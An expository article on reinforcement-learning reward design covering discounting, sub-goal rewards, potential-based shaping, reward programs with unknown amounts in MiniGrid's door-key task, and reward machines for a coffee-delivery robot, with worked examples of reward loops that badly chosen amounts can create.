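# Reward functions written as programs: expressing sub-goals, choosing reward amounts, and learning them from demonstrations

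## Rewards, sub-goals and the amounts a designer must choose

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. After each step, a rule called the reward function gives the agent a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. Artificial agents have no built-in sense of reward, so someone has to program the reward function, as Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues point out in *Reward Machines* (2020). Many tasks fall into stages, and a designer can write the reward function as a short program that recognises each stage and rewards the agent for it. The designer must still choose the size of each reward.

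### States, actions and returns

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do there. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

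return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The best policy is the one with the highest return on average.

Suppose a delivery robot stands in a corridor with a parcel. A side counter is one step to its left, and the main counter is three steps to its right. Delivery to the side counter pays 5, delivery to the main counter pays 10, and either one ends the run. All other steps pay nothing. With γ = 0.9 the two returns are:

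- side counter: 5
- main counter: 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1

So the best policy is to walk to the main counter. Researchers call a task like this episodic because its runs end. Tasks that go on indefinitely, such as managing a warehouse's stock, are continuing tasks.

### Why designers pay for sub-goals

The simplest reward function gives a reward only when the agent completes the task. Such a sparse reward is hard to learn from. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and until it happens to reach the goal, every trajectory returns zero, so there is no basis for preferring one trajectory to another. Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the number of possible behaviours often grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory, so reaching the goal by chance can take a very long time. If an agent has four actions at each step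 and only one particular sequence of 20 actions completes the task, there are 4²⁰ sequences to search, or about 1.1 trillion. If the reward function also rewards an event that must happen at step 10, the search splits into two searches of 4¹⁰ sequences, about a million each. Real tasks are easier than this because many sequences succeed, but designers reward sub-goals, which are intermediate events such as picking up a key, to shorten the search in the same way.

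Rewarding sub-goals can distract an agent from its main goal. A chess agent rewarded for every captured piece may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and stays motivated by trying to beat the previous day's time. If the runner gets a point for improving and no penalty for slowing down, the best plan is to slow down and improve repeatedly, so the reward function must also penalize slowing down.

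*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the exact condition for a safe bonus, which goes back to a theorem that Ng and colleagues published in 1999. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(starting state) remains. This is the same for every policy, so the agent gains nothing by going round in circles. Without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of bonus for moves between states has this guarantee, apart from a rescaling of the reward itself. A bonus that a designer simply attaches to an event therefore lacks the guarantee, and whether it does harm depends on its size relative to the other rewards.

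### Rewards written as programs

An ordinary reward function depends only on the current state, the action taken and the next state. That makes it awkward to reward a robot only the first time it picks up a parcel, or to reward a delivery only if the robot broke nothing on the way. Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, propose writing the reward function as a program in a small, human-readable language, with the whole trajectory so far as its input. The program can specify sub-goals, check whether an event has already happened, and attach conditions to a reward. An engineer can also constrain the reward amounts with inequalities, for example by requiring that no event earns more than the goal. According to Zhou and Li, such constraints are difficult to enforce in reward functions stored in neural networks because these lack interpretability.

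There is some evidence that programs can express the goals people have. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked participants to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom and translated 98 of the games into programs by hand. The five most common of the 126 distinct building blocks made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while half of the 126 appeared only once. Davidson and colleagues did not train reinforcement-learning agents on these programs, so the study leaves open how well agents learn from them.

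The game language of Davidson and colleagues requires every game to have two separate parts: a description of how to play, and a scoring rule that turns play into points. The designer of a reward program likewise chooses a structure and amounts. The structure is the events the program recognises, their order and the conditions on them, and the amounts are the sizes of its rewards and penalties. Zhou and Li assume that an engineer can supply the structure but that the right amounts are difficult to set. They call a program with blanks for the amounts a sketch, and each blank a hole. The automatic game generator that Davidson and colleagues built had similar trouble with amounts. One of its games had a sensible structure, stacking three blocks on the same taller block, but its scoring rule multiplied the count of successes by 0.4 for no apparent reason.

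Designers can also agree on a reward's structure but choose different amounts. When training language models, many give separate rewards for a correct answer and for correct formatting. According to *ToolRL* (2025), earlier work commonly gave correctness the higher weight, so that a model could not get a high reward through formatting alone.

### What changing the amounts does

A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Abel and Ho argue that the number acquires meaning only through the preferences between policies that it helps to express, and that very different numbers can express the same preferences. The simplest case is to multiply every reward by the same positive constant. With a factor of 100, the delivery robot's returns become:

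- side counter: 100 × 5 = 500
- main counter: 100 × 8.1 = 810

The main counter is still the better choice, because the constant multiplies every return equally. But raising only the side counter's reward from 5 to 9 changes the best policy, since 9 is more than 8.1. The best policy depends on the ratios between the amounts.

In a few cases a designer can derive the ratio from a stated aim, though most sub-goals have no formula for it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) concerns language models that should answer only when their confidence exceeds a target p. A correct answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −p/(1 − p), which is −9 when p is 0.9. If a model has a 95% chance of being right, the expected reward for answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer. At 80%, the expected reward is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1,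 so it should decline. Multiplying all three rewards by 0.1 changes the expected rewards to 0.05 and −0.1 but doesn't change the decisions.

Adding a constant to every step is a different matter. Suppose the designer charges the robot 2 per step, hoping to hurry it along:

- side counter: 5 − 2 = 3
- main counter: 8.1 − 2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 2.68

Now the side counter is best. If the designer instead gives the robot 2 per step, delivering to the main counter has a return of 13.52, but wandering forever has a return of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the best policy never delivers the parcel. The constant is added more times in longer trajectories, so it can change their ranking whenever episodes can differ in length. In a continuing task no trajectory ends, so a constant c adds c/(1 − γ) to every return and the ranking stays the same.

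Changing a single amount is harder to reason about. Roy attributes this to how rewards accumulate over time, discounting, and competition between different parts of the reward. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained simulated walking robots and raised the penalty for each fall from 1 to 100, keeping the structure of the reward the same. After each fall, the simulator returned the robot to its start. For a humanoid trained with the algorithm SAC, falls over 10,000 steps dropped from about 215 to 2, while the average reward per step, excluding the penalty, hardly changed (7.64 to 7.61). For a four-legged robot trained with another standard algorithm, DDPG, the same change cut the average reward from 7.13 to 4.60 and did not reduce the number of times the robot flipped over.

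### Why absolute size matters in practice

The claim that rescaling is harmless concerns the best policy. It does not guarantee that an algorithm will find that policy. Imagine that the delivery robot starts out equally likely to go left or right, and that a simple learning rule adds 0.01 times the return to the log-odds of whichever direction it has just tried. It happens to try the side counter first:

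- original rewards: 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, so the chance of going left rises from 50% to 51%
- rewards times 100: 0.01 × 500 = 5, so the chance of going left rises from 50% to 99%

In the second case the robot will rarely try the main counter, and may take a long time to discover that it pays more.

Real algorithms have more safeguards than this rule, but the scale of the reward still affects them. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) used DDQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, to adjust the settings of an evolutionary search. At problem size 100, dividing the reward by the problem size raised the rate at which training found good policies from 0.05 to 0.29. However, the good policies came early, and performance later diverged. The effect depends on the algorithm. In a follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning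 for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), normalising the reward helped PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, far less than it helped DDQN.

One remedy is to choose the scale deliberately. A solution in *CS234 ProblemSession2 Solutions*, from a Stanford reinforcement-learning course, multiplies non-negative rewards by (1 − γ) divided by the largest possible reward, which keeps every expected return between 0 and 1. For the delivery robot, that factor is 0.1/10 = 0.01. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) used similar reasoning to pick a multiplier of 0.05 for training robot controllers, and found that a small multiplier mattered much for stability. Lowering the learning rate would not have had the same effect, because the multiplier also interacts with regularisers such as weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero.

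Adding a constant to every reward can also impair learning, even in continuing tasks, where in theory it should make no difference. Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward and retrained their robots with four standard algorithms. On a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah, the trained policies lost between 55% and 96% of their advantage over random behaviour, depending on the algorithm. With γ = 0.99, an extra 100 per step adds 10,000 to the value of every state, so the network has to learn small but important differences between very large values. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward removed the problem. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) identifies a further cause in a common implementation of PPO, which applies a single limit to the combined size of the value and policy updates. A huge error in the value estimate therefore leaves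 very little room for updating the policy.

Some algorithms instead discard the scale of rewards altogether. GRPO, a method for training language models, scores several attempts at one problem against each other by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. *ViRA* (2026) proves that multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves these scores unchanged. A designer therefore can't always make a penalty matter less by making it smaller. Suppose five attempts are all correct and earn 1, but one of them loses ε for an unnecessary step. The average is 1 − ε/5 and the standard deviation is 2ε/5, so the penalized attempt scores −2 whether ε is 0.001 or 1.

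### Inferring rewards from behaviour

A designer who cannot name the right amounts may still be able to show the task done well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of an expert, and looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be a good choice. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If an expert always carries the parcel to the main counter, then 0.81 times the reward at the main counter must be at least as much as the reward at the side counter. Rewards of 10 and 5 satisfy this, as do 1,000 and 500, or 10 and 8. Setting every reward to zero also satisfies it, since every policy is then equally good. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) characterises the changes to a reward function that leave the best policies unchanged, including positive rescaling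 and the potential-based bonuses described above. The expert's choices alone cannot distinguish between reward functions that differ only in these ways, so any method that returns a single set of amounts needs a further assumption to choose them.

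## The door-key task: a reward program with five unknown amounts

The door-key task comes from MiniGrid, a set of small simulated worlds in which an agent moves from tile to tile. In the 8×8 version, a wall with a locked door divides the grid. The agent must pick up a key, unlock the door and reach a green goal tile on the other side. It sees at most the 7×7 tiles in front of it, and walls and closed doors block its view. The default reward is sparse, meaning the agent earns a reward only when it reaches the goal tile. Zhou and Li use this task to introduce their reward programs.

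### The sketch

A helper function labels the latest step of the trajectory with an event, such as unlocking the door or dropping the key, and the program looks up the reward for that event. Five of the amounts are blank. In plain words, the sketch is:

```
look at the latest step:
  reached the goal    ->  ?₁
  unlocked the door   ->  ?₂
  closed the door     ->  0 if (closings so far × ?₃) + ?₂ < 0, otherwise ?₃
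  picked up the key   ->  0 if the door was unlocked earlier, otherwise ?₄
  dropped the key     ->  0 if the door was unlocked earlier, otherwise ?₅
  anything else       ->  0
```

The lines for the goal and for unlocking have no conditions. Closing the door wastes an action, so ?₃ should be a penalty. The program counts how often the agent has closed the door, including the current step, and stops applying the penalty once the total penalty would exceed the reward for unlocking. With ?₂ = 0.5 and ?₃ = −0.2, the agent loses 0.2 for each of the first two closings. A third penalty would bring the total to 0.6, so the program doesn't penalize the third closing or any later ones.

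When the agent picks up or drops the key, the program checks the past steps to see whether the agent has already unlocked the door. If it hasn't, picking up the key earns ?₄ and dropping it earns ?₅, which would normally be negative. Once the agent has unlocked the door, it no longer needs the key, and picking it up or dropping it doesn't affect the reward.

The grid itself doesn't show how many times the agent has closed the door, so two steps that look identical can earn different rewards. (Reward machines keep track of the past in another way, with a finite set of stages.)

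Zhou and Li take the idea of a sketch from program synthesis, where a person writes an incomplete program and an algorithm completes it. Their definitions are:

- A sketch is an expression built from constants, holes, the input trajectory, and functions chosen for the task.
- A hole is a named unknown in the sketch. Putting numbers in all the holes gives a complete program, which turns a trajectory into a list of rewards, one per step.
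- A symbolic constraint is a logical combination of conditions on the holes, such as ?₄ + ?₅ ≤ 0. Zhou and Li use only lists of conditions that must all hold.

The design problem then consists of a sketch, its holes, the values the holes may take (here, any real numbers) and a constraint. Any assignment of values that satisfies the constraint counts as a solution, but Zhou and Li warn that a solution may still be an ineffective reward function.

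### Picking up the key again and again

Suppose a designer sets ?₄ = 0.2 for picking up the key and ?₅ = −0.1 for dropping it, with 0.5 for unlocking the door and 1 for the goal. The discount factor is 0.99, as in Zhou and Li's experiments. An agent that already holds the key can drop it and pick it up again on the next step:

- one round: −0.1 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.098
- rounds repeated forever, at two steps each: 0.098/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 4.9
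- finishing the task: at most 0.2 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.7, including the first pick-up and ignoring discounting

So the best policy is to keep dropping the key and picking it up, and never open the door. A time limit would not necessarily prevent this, because after 19 rounds, or 38 steps, the agent has already earned more than the 1.5 available for the door and the goal.

To find the amounts that close the loop, start from the moment when the agent holds the key. It keeps the reward for the first pick-up whatever it does next, so only the rest of the loop matters. Dropping the key adds ?₅ and picking it up one step later adds γ?₄. If ?₄ is positive, waiting longer only makes the second term smaller. The loop is therefore unprofitable exactly when

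?₅ + γ?₄ ≤ 0

In the example, the penalty for dropping the key must be at least 0.198. Zhou and Li require ?₄ + ?₅ ≤ 0, which means a penalty of at least 0.2. This is slightly stricter than necessary, but it works for every discount factor.

The designer could also prevent the loop by changing the program's structure. If the program rewarded only the first pick-up, the agent could not gain by repeating it, whatever the value of ?₄, as long as dropping the key didn't earn a reward. How much the amounts matter therefore depends partly on how the designer writes the conditions.

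### When the door penalty is too large

Increasing the penalty for closing the door can't change the best policy, because that policy never closes the door. But it can change what an agent learns before it finds that policy.

MiniGrid uses the same action to open a door and to close it, so an agent that still acts partly at random will often close the door it has just unlocked. Suppose that on a typical visit a half-trained agent unlocks the door, closes it once, and goes on to reach the goal one time in ten. Leaving aside discounting and the cap on the total penalty, a visit is worth:

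- if closing costs 0.2: 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4
- if closing costs 5: 0.5 − 5 + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4

Staying away from the door is worth 0. In the second case, training pushes the agent away from the door, so it may never get the practice it needs to walk through. Zhou and Li warn that an under-trained agent may stay away permanently.

The cap in the sketch prevents this by keeping the total penalty for closing the door at or below the reward for unlocking it, so the two together never leave the agent worse off than if it had stayed away.

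However, because of the cap, a designer who raises the penalty slightly to discourage closing the door can end up removing the penalty. With ?₂ = 0.5, the program applies a penalty of 0.5 once, but it never applies a penalty of 0.51, because even the first closing would exceed the cap. This jump is a practical consequence of putting holes inside a condition, which Zhou and Li note makes the reward a non-linear function of the amounts, whereas classic inverse reinforcement learning assumes a weighted sum.

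### The five constraints

Zhou and Li give five constraints for this sketch:

| Purpose | Constraint as printed |
|---|---|
| Reward reaching the goal | no amount is greater than ?₁ |
| Penalize dropping an unused key | ?₄ + ?₅ ≤ 0 |
| Reward unlocking the door | ?₃, ?₄ and ?₅ are no greater than ?₂ |
| Penalize closing the door | ?₃ ≤ 0 |
| Penalize door toggling only mildly | ?₂ + ?₃ ≤ 0 |

As printed, the last constraint requires the penalty for closing the door to be at least as large as the reward for unlocking it, but Zhou and Li say it is meant to limit the penalty. The printed version also conflicts with the cap. If the penalty is larger than ?₂, the program never applies it, so closing the door would go unpenalized unless the two amounts were equal.

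The intended constraint is probably ?₂ + ?₃ ≥ 0. The printed sign would make sense if the agent earned ?₂ every time it opened the door. Opening and closing the door would then be a loop like the one with the key, and the designer would want the sum to be no more than zero. But the sketch rewards unlocking, and a MiniGrid door stays unlocked once the agent has used the key.

The sign also affects the reward for reaching the goal. Setting all five amounts to −1 satisfies every constraint as printed, even though it penalizes the agent for reaching the goal. This assignment fails if the sign is reversed, because the reward for unlocking must then be at least as large as the penalty for closing, so it can't be negative. The reward for the goal must be at least as large as the reward for unlocking, so it can't be negative either.

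Even the corrected constraints leave infinitely many assignments. Multiplying all five amounts by the same positive number never breaks a constraint, though this changes only the scale. The ratios can also vary a great deal:

| ?₁ | ?₂ | ?₃ | ?₄ | ?₅ | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | finish the task |
| 1 | 1 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 | finish the task |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all policies are equally good |
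| 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −10 | 0 | never touch the key |

The constraints allow the last assignment because they set only upper limits on ?₄. The agent receives −10 for picking up the key and can earn at most 1.5 afterwards, so the best policy is not to pick it up. Zhou and Li describe ?₄ as a reward in their discussion of the loop, but none of the five constraints requires it to be positive.

A designer could add the conditions ?₄ ≥ 0 and ?₁ > 0, which would make finishing the task best under every permitted assignment. The designer would still not know whether the key should be worth a hundredth as much as the goal or the same amount, and this choice could affect how quickly an agent learns. Zhou and Li point out that some intermediate events are easy to reach but rarely lead to the goal, and that rewarding them can sidetrack an algorithm for many episodes. They narrow the choice by learning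 the amounts from demonstrations.

### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that are not potential-based, meaning not of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, illustrates the problem with a bicycle. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent can ride back and forth and gain 1 each time, without limit. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back also loses 3. It then gives −4, and a step forward and back gives −2 in total, the same as with no bonus.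 Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem. They rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away, and the agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

For the door-key task, let Φ be 0 when the agent has no key and 0.2 when it holds the key in front of the locked door. With γ = 0.99, the bonuses are:

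- picking up the key: 0.99 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.198
- dropping it: 0.99 × 0 − 0.2 = −0.2
- keeping hold of it for a step: 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.002

Dropping the key and picking it up again earns −0.2 + 0.99 × 0.198 = −0.00398. Standing still with the key for two steps earns −0.002 − 0.99 × 0.002 = −0.00398. The returns are equal, so the agent gains nothing by dropping the key.

This works for any loop. Over k steps, from state s₀ to state sₖ, the discounted bonuses are

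[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵏ⁻¹[γΦ(sₖ) − Φ(sₖ₋₁)] = γᵏΦ(sₖ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the agent ends where it began, the total is (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s₀). This is zero without discounting, and otherwise it depends only on the starting state and the number of steps.

The proof that the best policy stays the same is short. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It is the expected value of the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the best next action:

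Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the original equation with the bonus added to the reward and Q − Φ in place of Q. So the bonus lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action stays the same. Klassen adds that the same shift applies to the value of any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the bonus is also nearly optimal without it.

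Potential-based bonuses are subtracted when the agent reaches the goal, so they don't increase the total reward. Suppose Φ is 0 at the start, 0.2 with the key, 0.7 once the agent has unlocked the door, and 0 at the goal. Without discounting, the agent gets 0.2 for the key, 0.5 for the door, and 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 at the goal. The total is 1, the same as with no bonuses. Zhou and Li's sketch doesn't subtract the bonuses, so the same amounts bring the total to 1.7.

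The sketch can still be correct, because a bonus without the guarantee may mislead an agent in some environment but not in the designer's. In the door-key task, the extra 0.7 doesn't harm the best policy once the penalty for dropping the key is large enough.

### Choosing a potential

The theorem holds for every potential, so it doesn't help in choosing one. According to Klassen, the ideal potential would be the best achievable return from each state. Every state would then have a value of zero in the modified problem, which would make learning easy, but a designer who knew those returns would have little need to train an agent.

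Ng and colleagues use estimates instead. One of their tests is a grid in which each step costs 1 and a move goes in the intended direction about 80% of the time. Their potential is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, which roughly estimates the remaining cost. Another test is closer to the door-key task, since the agent must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal. The potential is

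Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of sub-goals completed and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed. The 0.5 assumes that the agent is halfway through its current stage. Each flag raises the potential by t/5, so the bonus for a flag is an estimate of the steps that the agent no longer has to take.

The same reasoning would give amounts for the door-key task. If each step gives a reward of -1 and the task takes about 30 steps, the three stages take about 10 steps each, so getting the key and opening the door should each raise the potential by 10. This assumes that the stages are equally long, but finding the key may take much longer than walking from the door to the goal.

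According to course slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the best policy doesn't change. In the door-key task, if Φ were −0.2 when the agent held the key, picking up the key would reduce the reward by 0.198 and dropping it would add 0.2. The agent would at first learn to avoid the key, although the best policy would still be to fetch it.

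It is also unclear how much potentials help outside small problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that earlier reports of faster learning came mostly from grid worlds and other simple systems. Most successes in robotics have relied on direct bonuses, which lack the guarantee and require the designer to get the amounts right. The slides from Brown University give the example of a bicycle agent that earns rewards for balancing and for reaching a goal. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the agent may ride in circles instead, and the slides describe weighing the two rewards against each other as tricky in practice.

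### Whether reward programs are easier to read

Zhou and Li argue that a reward program is structured and interpretable, and that large finite-state machines are cumbersome to design and can be hard to understand. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Their experiments measure how well and how quickly agents learn, and did not ask anyone to read and explain a reward function. A direct test might show engineers the same reward as a program and as a finite-state machine, and ask them to predict what an agent would do or to find a deliberate mistake.

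The door-key sketch provides a little evidence on both sides. Because the cap and the constraints are written out, a reader can compare them and notice that the last inequality probably has the wrong sign. Such a mistake would be very hard to find in a neural network's parameters. But the apparent mistake still ended up in the paper. And although the sketch is only a few lines long, a reader has to put in numbers and work through the steps to discover that an agent may play with the key forever, or that a penalty of 0.51 has no effect.

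## The coffee-delivery task: sub-goals as states of a reward machine

The door-key program searches the whole trajectory each time it checks what has already happened. A reward machine stores only the current stage of the task and updates it after every step. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduce the idea with an office building, represented as a small grid on which a robot moves up, down, left or right. Some squares hold a coffee station, the mail, an office or a decoration. The robot picks up coffee, delivers it or breaks a decoration by stepping on the corresponding square. The task is to bring coffee to the office without breaking any decorations.

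### The machine and its two stages

The machine for this task has two working states:

```
u₀ (no coffee yet)
  coffee, no decoration   ->  u₁,   reward 0
  decoration              ->  end,  reward 0
  anything else           ->  u₀,   reward 0
u₁ (has coffee)
  office, no decoration   ->  end,  reward 1
  decoration              ->  end,  reward 0
  anything else           ->  u₁,   reward 0
```

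A machine of this kind has five parts:

- U, a finite set of states (here u₀ and u₁)
- u₀, the state in which it starts
- F, a set of terminal states, which end the episode
- δᵤ(u, σ), the next state when the events σ occur in state u
- δᵣ(u, σ), the reward for that transition

The events come from a labelling function L(s, a, s′), which the designer must also supply. It maps each step in the environment to the set of events that occurred, such as {coffee} or the empty set. Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine with these parts a simple reward machine. In their general version, each machine state has a reward function instead of single numbers, so the reward can also depend on details of the step, such as how much force a robot used.

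Here are two runs, leaving out moves onto empty squares:

| Run | Robot steps on | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | office | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| | coffee station | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| | office | u₁ → end | 1 |
| Failed | coffee station | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| | decoration | u₁ → end | 0 |

In the successful run, the robot enters the office twice but earns a reward only the second time. No reward function that depends only on the robot's position and movement could do this. The policy therefore depends on the pair (s, u), where s is the state of the environment and u is the state of the machine. These pairs are the states of their product. A 12-by-9 grid has 108 positions and the machine has two working states, so the product has 216 working states. In the product, the reward depends only on the current step, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can be used.

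### What the agent gains from seeing the machine

An agent usually receives rewards without access to the rule that produces them. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the agent the reward machine and describe three ways to use it.

In the first, counterfactual experience, the agent learns from each step as if it had taken that step in every machine state. Suppose the robot walks into the office without coffee. An ordinary learner would record that the move earned nothing in u₀. With the machine, the agent can also work out that the same move would have earned 1 in u₁, so it can learn the way to the office before it has ever found coffee. With Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, the method still converges to a best policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The added experiences are valid because the machine state doesn't affect how the robot moves.

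The second is task decomposition, in which the agent learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine, such as "get coffee", and a higher-level policy that chooses between them. These smaller problems are easier to solve, but each policy is trained to finish its own stage as quickly as possible, so the robot learns to go to the nearest coffee station even if another would make the whole trip shorter.

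The third is automated shaping, which computes potential-based bonuses from the machine. The algorithm treats each transition as a single step and calculates the best return from each machine state. With γ = 0.9 this is 1 for u₁ and 0.9 for u₀. The potentials are these values with a minus sign, and terminal states have a potential of 0. The rewards become:

- waiting without coffee: 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09
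- picking up coffee: 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0
- waiting with coffee: 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1
- breaking a decoration: 0.9 without coffee, 1 with coffee
- delivering the coffee: 1 + 1 = 2

The reward of 1 for breaking a decoration doesn't change the best policy, even though it looks like a mistake. A robot that wanders forever without coffee collects 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, and a robot that breaks a decoration on its first step also collects 0.9. Every run gains exactly 0.9, so delivering the coffee is still best.

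### Results in four environments

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary learning on the product. Across four tasks and 60 runs in the office, counterfactual experience quickly led to the best policies, while decomposition learned faster at first but settled on worse ones. They found the same pattern on ten tasks in a grid world modelled on Minecraft, where ordinary Q-learning performed very poorly.

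The difference between the two methods is clearest with HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot. In one task, the robot earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points, less a small penalty for using force. It completed 9 laps in 1,000 steps on average with counterfactual experience and around 6 with decomposition. The decomposed policies ran at full speed until they reached each point and then overshot it, whereas the policies learned with counterfactual experience slowed down in time to turn. Ordinary learning was no better than random after 30 million steps. In a second task, the robot earned 1,000 only for reaching a distant point, with four unrewarded points on the way. Decomposition did best in this task, reaching the end in under 90 steps, while counterfactual experience was unreliable.

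These methods need less experience but more computation:

| Average training time | Ordinary learning | Counterfactual experience | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 s | 32.1 s | 38.6 s |
| Minecraft-like world, ten tasks | 1.3 min | 49.2 min | 62.4 min |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 h | 23.4 h | 37.1 h |

Shaping helped Q-learning and counterfactual experience in the two grid worlds but made decomposition worse. In the water world, where an agent must touch moving balls in a given order, shaping lowered the performance of every method when one network learned all ten tasks.

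### Sequences, loops and counting

A finite machine can express sequences (coffee, then office), conditions (no broken decorations) and loops (patrol four locations repeatedly). It can also allow sub-goals in any order, such as collecting coffee and mail. It can distinguish between histories that regular expressions can tell apart. Any reward that depends only on the current step needs just one state.

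A finite machine needs a separate state for each number, so it can only count up to a fixed limit. This is enough for the door-key sketch, where the cap eventually makes the count irrelevant. With 0.5 for unlocking the door and −0.2 for closing it, the machine has to distinguish zero, one, and two or more closings. With amounts of 1 and −0.01, it has to distinguish 101 counts. The program has the same few lines in both cases, but the size of the machine depends on the reward amounts.

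*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the reward machine. A transition can raise or lower a counter, and can depend on whether the counter is zero. In the paper's example, the agent moves around a grid with letters on it and must see A some number of times, then B once, then C as many times as it saw A. The number varies between episodes and has no upper limit. If the agent sees A, A, B, C, C, the counter goes 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, and the automaton then gives a reward of 1. The automaton needs only two working states for this task. Every reward machine is a counting automaton that never changes its counters. With two counters, a counting automaton can carry out any computation a Turing machine can.

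In practice, a counter mostly makes the machine's description shorter. If episodes last at most 100 steps, the agent can see A at most 49 times in a successful run, so a finite machine with about a hundred states would also work. A counter doesn't make the learning problem smaller, because the policy still has to take the counter's value into account. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead extends the machine with a stack, a memory in which only the last item stored is accessible.

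### Translating temporal logic

A designer can also describe the task in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with words such as "eventually" and "until", and have software construct the machine. The coffee task is:

(no decoration) until (coffee and ((no decoration) until office))

In this translation, each state of the reward machine can be understood as the part of the formula that remains to be satisfied. In u₀, that is the whole formula. In u₁, once the robot has coffee, it is "(no decoration) until office". The episode ends either after delivery, when nothing remains, or after a broken decoration, when the formula can no longer be satisfied. According to *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), reward machines cover everything that temporal logic can express about finite runs.

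Requirements about endless behaviour, such as a robot having to keep returning to its charger forever, are harder to express. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) argues that reward machines fail to capture some of them because discounting gives the machine a finite horizon. With γ = 0.9 and a constant reward per step, everything after step 100 makes up less than 0.003% of the return, so the robot has almost no reason to meet the requirement after that.

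The formula defines success but doesn't specify how much reward to give. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) notes that existing methods often use the simplest amounts, 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

### Tasks that fit no reward on the current state

A designer could specify the coffee task without a reward machine by including "has coffee" in the environment state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied what rewards can express when the states are fixed and the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they proved that there are tasks no such reward function can express.

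*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains one type of counterexample, in which a policy is acceptable only if it chooses different actions in two states. For example, a robot might pass two junctions and need to turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. Left-right is better than left-left only if turning right at the second junction earns more than turning left, and right-left is better than right-right only if turning left there earns more. No reward amounts satisfy both conditions. A reward machine solves the problem by using a separate state for each first turn and giving a reward of 1 if the second turn is different.

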